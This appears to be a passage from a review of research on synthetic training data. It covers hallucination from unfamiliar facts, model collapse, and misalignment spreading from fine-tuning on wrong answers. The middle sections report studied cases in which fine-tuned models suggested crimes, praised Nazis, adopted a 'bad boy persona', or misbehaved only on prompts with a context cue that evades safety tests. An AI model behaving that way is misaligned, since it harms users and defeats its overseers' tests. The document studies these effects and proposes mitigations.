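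The effect was small. In one test, statements with a new tag did better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. Their model had also seen many examples of what each tag meant, whereas a model that sees a warning on only a few suspect documents has little chance to learn what it means. A developer who can identify the wrong examples well enough to label them would usually do better to delete them.

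## Why can correct training data still make a model hallucinate?

A correct training answer can still teach a model to guess. Suppose a generator uses a guideline to write a question about a drug's dose for newborns, with the correct figure as the answer. If the student model's earlier training data didn't cover the drug, the student has no basis for that figure, so the example trains it to guess confidently. After thousands of such examples, the student may give precise doses for any drug, even one missing from its training data.

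*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) credits this argument to John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg. If it is right, a dataset can suit one student model and harm another, depending on what each has already learned. A stronger teacher may also do more harm than a weaker one, because it has learned more facts that the student hasn't.

### Copying a teacher's style

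In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. A test of factual questions about Wikipedia topics gave a very different picture (percent correct; ChatGPT scored 31):

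| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The students had learned mostly style from the conversations. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout.

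The results don't show whether unfamiliar facts caused the lower scores, because nobody had checked which facts the student models had already learned. The researchers suspect a mismatch between conversational training data and a short-answer test. The 6,000 targeted questions helped even though ChatGPT wrote the answers, probably because they taught the student models to answer briefly from what they had already learned.

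### Testing known and unknown facts

A year later, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which facts a mid-sized PaLM 2 model could already recall, they asked it each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. For example, when asked where Benedict is, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. All the training answers were correct, and the test questions covered other facts.

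The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. With further training, the model learned them and its test accuracy fell. When every training fact was unknown, its accuracy on facts it had previously known well fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

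A simple formula summarises the pattern:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the shares of the dataset that consist of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned to answer. When u rises by a tenth of the dataset, accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on types of questions absent from the training data.

Stopping early avoids most of the damage, and so does removing the unknown facts. Another option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right at its peak. The model trained on the changed answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it gave fewer right answers (36% of all questions) but far fewer wrong ones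 (22%, down from 57%), which is probably a good trade where wrong answers are worse than missing ones, as in a hospital.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it was trained to give to other unfamiliar questions. A model trained to answer such questions with precise figures will produce precise figures, while one trained to answer "I don't know" is more likely to say that.

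### Later replications

Two later experiments found the same harm in other models. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through varied biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000. When they replaced all the training questions of one type, such as birth years, with questions about people the model had never seen, its accuracy on that type for people it had already learned about fell from an average of 54% to 25%.

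The harm depended on the mix of questions as well as the number of unknown facts. A small set of birth-year questions about unknown people did much more harm when the dataset had no birth-year questions about known people. Generated data could easily have this problem, for example if every dosage question is about a new drug. Adding some known facts at the end of training largely undid the harm, and worked better than mixing the same examples in throughout.

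Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained the same Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. A model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%.

### Guessing or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues think that new facts overwrite old ones about similar things, and doubt that the model is learning to guess. To test this, they taught the model which countries made-up places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", spliced from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning facts about places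 with codes never lowered it by more than 4 points. If unfamiliar facts taught the model to guess, both kinds should have done similar harm.

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each name to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece:

push on Milan's answer = learning rate × effect on the scores of the answers × overlap between "Bergadena" and "Milan"

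The pushes from different new facts partly cancel, so their combined push grows with √(M × average squared overlap), where M is the number of new facts. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when this combined push exceeds the lead that "Italy" had over other answers. This predicts which names should do the most harm, but not exactly how much. With 10,000 facts, the losses followed the predicted order: 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of codes and names, and 10.3 for realistic names.

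This is good evidence that interference explains much of the loss of known facts, but guessing could also be a real effect. The evidence against guessing is weaker because the model might have learned to guess only when a name looks like a code, and because the test covered only places the model already knew. The original worry was largely about confident answers to questions the model can't answer.

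Interference would be a problem in specialised fields, where new terms often look like old ones, as with the many related drugs whose names share an ending. But if interference is the cause, developers can teach a model new facts and still keep most old ones. Kaplan and colleagues briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised the model for drifting from the copy's output probabilities while it learned the new facts. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. A developer who only wants to teach a task can use a simpler method and update only the model's attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept its old ones.

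### Reference text or the model's own text

Most of these tests use one-line answers, but *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (July 2025) examined which training data makes a model more accurate when it writes whole paragraphs. For biographies, the training text came from Wikipedia and from the model itself, which wrote ten biographies of each person.

The researchers split both kinds of text into single claims and compared two filters. One kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, which by definition included every claim in the Wikipedia text. The other kept the claims that a probe of the model's internal activity classed as true. They had trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, labeled using Wikipedia. Another model joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, the training answer became a refusal.

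The probe deleted more claims than the Wikipedia check, and shorter biographies may be more accurate, so the researchers controlled for length. For each person, they counted the claims left in each of the four versions and cut every version to the smallest count. If the counts were 12, 9, 7 and 5, each version kept five claims. They also made a version with the same number of unchecked claims, picked at random from the model's own text.

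They then asked the trained models about 932 other people. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Source of training text | Claims kept | Supported claims (%) | Claims per biography | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | All supported | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia | Chosen by the probe | 66.9 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| Mistral | Random | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
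| Mistral | Supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| Mistral | Chosen by the probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

The random version, which used unchecked text from Mistral, worked about as well as Wikipedia and accounts for 24 of the 47 points separating the untrained model from the best one. About half of the total gain therefore doesn't depend on choosing the right claims, and probably comes mainly from shorter answers and more refusals. Choosing claims that Wikipedia supports added 16 points, and choosing them with the probe instead added another 7.

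Training made the biographies more accurate but considerably less detailed. The untrained model made roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography. The best version made about 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported claims, and refused to write 29% of the biographies.

Correct training data made two of the three models worse at writing summaries of books and films. Llama 2's supported share fell from 47.4% to 25.8% after training on plot summaries from Wikipedia, and Gemma's fell from 28.7% to 21.4%. When the probe removed claims from the same summaries, Llama 2's share recovered to 37.3%. Training on its own filtered text gave about 59%. The result with Wikipedia summaries is the clearest case of correct text increasing hallucination, and Llama 2's partial recovery suggests unfamiliar claims were part of the reason.

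Mistral's best training text was less accurate than the alternatives. Wikipedia supported 85.6% of the claims kept by the probe and 100% of those kept by the Wikipedia check. The researchers conclude that familiarity can matter more than accuracy, but some of the probe's advantage may come from vagueness. The probe tended to keep shorter claims, such as that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer "published books", while the Wikipedia check kept the fact that he was a professor at Halle. Both claims count equally in the scoring, so a student model trained on vague claims can score well by writing vaguely.

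A probe also can't correct a false belief. If the model has learned a wrong dose and represents it internally as true, the probe will tend to keep the claim, and training will reinforce it. For example, Slocum and colleagues' probe missed most of the invented events they had taught a model. Comparing claims with a reference could catch such errors, if the reference is right.

Training a model on its own text also doesn't add knowledge. Filtering raised Mistral's supported share on medical terms from 34.6% to 68.8% because Mistral already knew something about them. If a model knew nothing about a hospital's new protocol, the same method would only teach it to refuse.

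### Why continued pretraining can still work

These results seem to conflict with the success of continued pretraining, which is meant to teach unfamiliar facts. However, the two kinds of experiment differ in how often they repeat each fact, how they present it, and what the training is for.

Gekhman and colleagues presented each fact up to 50 times in a single wording, whereas EntiGraph's training data can express the same fact in many wordings and contexts.

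The format of the training text also matters. A short question and answer trains the student to produce a fact with almost no context. A document provides context, and most of its words can be predicted without knowing the new fact. However, continued pretraining doesn't prevent the harm if the text consists of short questions and answers. When Dang and colleagues used it to teach new facts in that format, accuracy on known people's birth years fell from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, the new facts reduced it from 81.7% to 13.0%. They attribute the larger drop to the greater number of model updates.

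Training on plain documents can also make a model hallucinate. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people who weren't in their training data. Fine-tuning the models on new people then quickly damaged what they had learned about the earlier ones.

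The biggest difference is that tests of continued pretraining mostly measure whether the student has learned the new documents, while Gekhman and colleagues measured what happened to its other knowledge. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the largest Active Reading experiment, for example, training improved the model's recall of obscure facts but weakened its maths and programming.

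A developer can use both findings by first teaching the student the facts through varied documents, then fine-tuning it on questions about them, when many of the facts will already be familiar. Dang and colleagues prepared their comparison model this way. The developer should still check which questions the student can answer before fine-tuning, and afterwards test the student on facts that the documents don't cover.

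### Teaching a model when not to answer

Another problem is that if every generated question comes from a passage that answers it, the student gets no examples of questions it should decline. This is why 20% of the factual questions in SYNTH are ones a model shouldn't answer confidently, such as absurd or ambiguous questions.

The developers tested how often the resulting models made things up by asking them about 500 topics from the Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH. A judge model split each reply into claims and checked them against the article. *It's All Training* reports precision, the share of claims that the article supports, leaving out those it neither supports nor contradicts. The 600-million-parameter model reached 79.3%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on more than 200 times as much text. A 13-billion-parameter SYNTH model reached 81.7%, about the same as two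 similar models trained mainly on web text (82.6% and 82.9%).

These comparisons favour SYNTH, since all the topics came from its source articles. They also can't isolate the effect of the refusals, because the models differ in many other ways. The written reasoning in SYNTH's answers seems to help too. When the developers removed it and left the questions and answers unchanged, the smaller model's score on a truthfulness test fell 9 points.

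A further test used 600 topics that were not in SYNTH's source articles. The larger SYNTH model declined to answer about 67% of them, compared with 20% of the topics it had trained on, so it had learned to refuse more often when it lacked knowledge. But it didn't refuse often enough. When it did answer, its precision was only 62%, meaning that the articles contradicted more than a third of its checkable claims. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters for each token, declined only 7% of the topics and had a precision of 81%, presumably because it had read about more of them.

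## Can wrong answers in one domain change a model's behaviour elsewhere?

Training a model on bad answers about one subject can make it behave harmfully on subjects the training didn't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

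### Wrong advice in eight fields

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025) tested whether ordinary wrong advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each question. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave every copy 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

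Training on wrong answers produced misaligned models in every field, while training on correct answers never did. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one copy trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The researchers then mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, and when 75% of the code answers were wrong. A generator that writes from memory could plausibly reach a 25% error rate in a specialised field, since GPT-4.1 got about three in ten of the Brazilian guideline questions wrong. But GPT-4.1's errors were accidental, which may change their effect.

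### The persona explanation

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature that stood out among about 2.1 million responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. It was more active in all the misaligned models. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in a misaligned copy suppressed the bad behaviour, so it seems to help cause that behaviour.

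Their explanation is that during its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the training data easier to predict, so fine-tuning strengthens that character. Its other habits then appear when somebody asks about money or politics. Some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong answers wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona" before answering.

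The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, for both health and code, even though behaviour tests still showed no misalignment at that level. A developer with access to a model's internal activity could therefore use the feature as an early warning, at least for this kind of misalignment.

The bad behaviour spreads more easily to some requests than others. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained a model on bad answers for one combination at a time. Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task in another topic than to another task in the same topic. Training on bad medical advice would therefore tend to harm a model's financial advice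 more than its medical summaries, and a developer who tests a medical model only on medicine could miss that harm.

### How much wrong data is too much?

A second experiment on thresholds is harder to use. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. They tested obvious and subtle errors separately, except in coding, and repeated each of the 35 set-ups three times. A language model graded the answers to 100 questions per field.

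The paper contradicts itself about datasets in which 10% to 25% of answers are wrong. Its abstract reports that these errors "dramatically" degrade performance in the field but leave moral alignment intact. The results section describes the effect on both as insignificant, while the conclusion reports a dramatic drop in both with just 10% wrong. All three report that models do much better once at least half of the answers are correct.

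There are other reasons for caution. A model generated the test questions. The graphs also use the original GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data, although it had not been fine-tuned, so the comparison can't show how much of the harm came from wrong answers and how much, if any, came from fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training-data services and so has a commercial interest in developers worrying about data quality.

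The thresholds in the graphs are also higher than those OpenAI found. In finance, health and law, a noticeable effect on moral alignment appeared only when more than 75% of answers were wrong, and in coding there was none. Neither experiment supports treating a particular error rate as safe.

Mixing in good data can also hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They also asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like the training data. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of these answers were misaligned, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

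The effect also occurs when the training data isn't code. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. *ContextLift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on diluted bad data, which gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time, but 11.5% to 22% of the time when the prompt contained a cue from the field of the bad data.

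This matters for domain adaptation because developers often mix specialised examples with general text to preserve a model's other abilities. If the wrong answers are all in the specialised part, the model may pass a general safety test and misbehave only when a prompt resembles text from the hospital or law firm it was adapted for. Safety tests should therefore include questions on unrelated topics, written in the style of the specialised training data.

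### Reversing the effect

Training on correct examples can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code (the paper also gives the figure as 200). Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, so the examples did not have to come from the original field.

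Later work suggests this recovery is less complete than it looked. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations and found almost no misalignment on standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, which is low but about ten times the rate without it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a Qwen model apparently recover after 40 examples of safe financial advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched their lengths. They did not test OpenAI's examples, so 120 may still be a fair figure for that case.

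A developer who finds the wrong answers before training can delete or correct them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two using 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations. The figures are the percentage of misaligned answers from the trained model:

| Share of the bad advice changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
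| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Deleting even half of the bad advice barely helped, while correcting half of it halved the misalignment rate. Part of the benefit of correction comes from having more good medical answers of any kind. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deleting and correcting a quarter. These tests changed only the bad half of the data and always left much of it in place, so they don't show whether deletion helps when a filter finds nearly all the errors.

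### Which bad examples matter most?

Deletion may do so little because a few hundred bad examples are enough to cause misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of that advice, about 300 examples, had roughly the same effect.

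Some examples were more harmful than others. The researchers scored each one by how closely its effect on the model's weights resembled a change that makes harmful answers more likely. They retrained the model without a fifth of the data. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered misalignment to about 40%, removing a random fifth did almost nothing, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to nearly 55%. Cleaning a dataset can therefore make the model worse if it removes the mildest bad examples and leaves the others.

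These examples are hard to identify by reading. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but the link was only moderate. The ranking also varied between models. Scores from Qwen or Llama worked less well for choosing what to remove from OLMo's data, so a list of dangerous examples made for one student model may not suit another.

Forecasting the harm from a whole dataset works somewhat better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected over 5,000 cases in which a model was trained on a dataset and either did or did not become more prone to a fault such as flattery or deception. They asked leading language models to predict the outcome from the data. Across pairs of cases, one where the fault increased and one where it didn't, the models gave the first a higher risk between 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

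A purpose-built system reached 80%. One model inspects the dataset, and another rates how coherently the data pushes towards the fault, giving little weight to scattered noise. A simple formula combines this rating with how broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour, how common the fault usually is, and how often the student already shows it. The outcomes came from multiple-choice tests. Cleaning ordinary training data with the system usually reduced misalignment on those tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

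### Do honest mistakes have the same effect?

Nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments were intentional. A generator writing medical questions for a hospital is meant to be accurate, so its mistakes are unintended and may not suggest a malicious character. None of the experiments isolates unintended mistakes, so the evidence about them is indirect.

In the original research on insecure code, Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same code paired with requests that asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models passed the standard tests. A helpful assistant could have written the code in response to such requests. The protection is incomplete. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues later added a similar teaching context to the test questions.

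The most direct evidence concerns what the student model treats as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had a model write wrong answers on harmless subjects (school maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules) and then make them worse in three rounds of rewriting. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. If the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, an answer at the lowest level might be Madrid, and one at the highest might be that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

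The less the student believed the wrong answers before being trained on them, the more misaligned it became. With maths training data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% when disbelief was lowest to over 60% when it was highest. After training, the student wrote wrong answers of its own but still tended to prefer the right ones in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this conflict causes the misalignment, because the student has learned to state what it takes to be false.

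The researchers then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events whose true outcomes the student already knew. For one dataset, they told the generator to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. For another, they gave it a coherent description of a world in which the same outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and it also led the student to believe the false outcome more.

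Honest mistakes probably resemble the coherent version, because nothing would lead the generator to write as if it were lying. A student model in a specialised field also often lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake. Similarly, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread less from artificial tasks that the model had not learned well. In such cases, the student is more likely to learn the mistake as fact than to change its behaviour elsewhere.

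Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which seems to conflict with the results on belief. However, they excluded absurd answers from their count, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers. GPT-4o may also have recognised the subtle errors as wrong.

A student model can also become misaligned without reading text from a generator that was told to be wrong. In another OpenAI experiment, reasoning models became misaligned after writing their own answers and receiving only a score, though the scoring still deliberately favoured wrong answers.

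Honest mistakes are therefore most worrying when the student's existing answers are more accurate than the generator's. This could happen when a developer uses a small, cheap generator to train a strong student, or when the generator was trained on a law that has since changed. The size of that risk is uncertain because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on datasets in which every answer was wrong, while most generated datasets are mostly right. They also did not test training on documents, or facts about events after the student's original training.

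Safety filters missed nearly all of the false facts. Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false datasets, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison. These filters are designed to detect harm, not falsehood, so checking the examples against a reliable source could still have caught the errors.

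### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a trait from training data that contains no errors and never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it had before the training. Misaligned models passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

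Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can carry a trait too. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. A judge model discarded every paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words related to the animal. After training on 10,000 of the remaining examples, another copy of the model chose dolphins 19 points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was small or uncertain for three other animals. The preference for dolphins rose almost as much (18 points) when the sentences described dolphins as vicious bullies.

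Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction. This shift makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model trained to reproduce those numbers learns much the same shift and also starts to favour cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the generator's activity as it wrote, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

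This also explains why the effect occurs mainly when the generator and the student share a starting model. Different models represent cats differently, so a shift that helps predict one model's numbers doesn't help predict another's. In a test, applying OLMo's own shift made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same instruction. Gisler and colleagues mention one report of transfer between different models, but the text in that case still contained some associations with the trait.

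Other results from 2026 suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a copy with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

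This is only partly reassuring for domain adaptation, because many developers use LoRA and may keep the same standing instructions after training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested, again with LoRA and after both rules and a judge model had filtered the data.

A filter that checks only the content of examples can't be relied on to stop this kind of transfer, because each example may be accurate and harmless. Askin and colleagues showed that the generator doesn't need to write the text. Their student model wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned copy of the same model supplied only the probability it would have given to each word. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it trained on answers the copy had written.

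A judge model's scores may also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students on rewards from a judge with a hidden trait, and some of the students acquired it. Transfer was unreliable, since the same trait could pass to one student and not to another. They tested rewards, which steer a student more directly than a filter's decision to keep or discard an example.

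Checking the generator is therefore as important as checking its text. A developer can test the generator for unwanted behaviour before using it, record which model wrote each example, and choose a generator from a different model family than the student. Using a different family can make the training data less effective, because students sometimes learn better from text close to their own style. When a model writes its own training data, the risk arises if the copy doing the writing has been fine-tuned or given a strong persona, since an unchanged copy has no new trait to pass on.

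Changes to the training process may also limit the transfer. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* detected and blocked it without reducing performance on the intended task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method that weakened the transfer and kept most of the student's gains in school maths.

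## Do errors grow when each model trains on the last one's output?

Most of the methods described so far use only one round of training. In a repeated loop, each student model generates the training data for the next model, which can learn the old errors, add its own and pass on both.

Some developers deliberately train each model on the last one's output, but this can also happen by accident. For example, a hospital might adapt a model to its patient records, use it to draft new records, and later train a newer model on the whole archive. The newer model would then learn partly from the older one's output.

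### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of what can go wrong. It defines "model collapse" as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. At first the models lose rare cases. Later their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

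Loss of variety doesn't require a bad model, because sampling alone can cause it. Suppose blood pressure in a population follows a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In each round, a program draws M values from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these as the new curve. Any set of values lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the calculated variance comes out a little low on average:

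expected new variance = (1 − 1/M) × old variance

With M = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Values at least three standard deviations from the mean originally occur about once in 370 draws. A curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance would produce those values about once in 1.4 million draws.

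Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, where M is the number of samples in each round. This keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. The number of rounds before collapse is roughly proportional to M, so collapse from sampling alone is slow when the datasets are large.

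They also calculated how quickly a model loses words if it learns only how often each one occurs. A word that appears once in a large original dataset has about a 63% chance of surviving the first round and a 16% chance of surviving ten. For a word that appears ten times, the chance of surviving ten rounds is about 82%, and for one that appears a hundred times it is almost 100%. A lost word can't return, because no later dataset contains it. In a medical archive, the words at risk would include the names of rare diseases.

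### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for several generations.

They measured the models' perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they kept no real text after the first round, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the real text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. The second set of models also trained for twice as many passes, so the comparison isn't exact. Before any fine-tuning, the model's perplexity was 115, so even the later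 generations learned a good deal from generated text.

The samples look worse than you would expect from the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition didn't help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

The experiment's conditions made collapse more likely. Nobody filtered the text, and the generator used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual wording. The experiment shows that collapse can happen within a few generations, but not that it would happen to a developer who keeps the original documents and checks what the generator writes.

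### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the harsher test by Shumailov and colleagues, each new synthetic dataset replaced the previous one. In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers more often add new data to their existing data, and compare the two practices.

Their clearest result is for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real examples. Each later model learns from examples labelled by the one before, with fresh random noise in the labels. If e is the first model's expected error, the expected error of the nth model is:

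replacing the data: e × n

adding to the data: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When new data replaces old, each round's noise adds e to the squared error, and later rounds don't remove it. When data accumulates, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the dataset, so its noise shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds only e/n² to the squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6 times e, or about 1.64e.

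Accumulated datasets are also larger, which might seem to explain the benefit. To check this, the researchers considered synthetic datasets that grow at the same rate but contain no earlier data. The error then grows more slowly than with datasets of constant size, but still without limit. These are the errors by their formulas, as multiples of the first model's error:

| Model | New data replaces old | New data replaces old, in growing amounts | New data joins old |
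|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (real data only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Even in the best column, the loop leaves the model with a higher error than the 1 a developer would get by training once on the real data and stopping. The result shows that the error stays bounded, but it doesn't show that repeated training on synthetic data is useful.

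Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Error rose over the rounds when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. For an image model that generated faces, error kept rising slowly even with accumulated data, and the model stopped generating details such as glasses.

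### When the generator is consistently wrong

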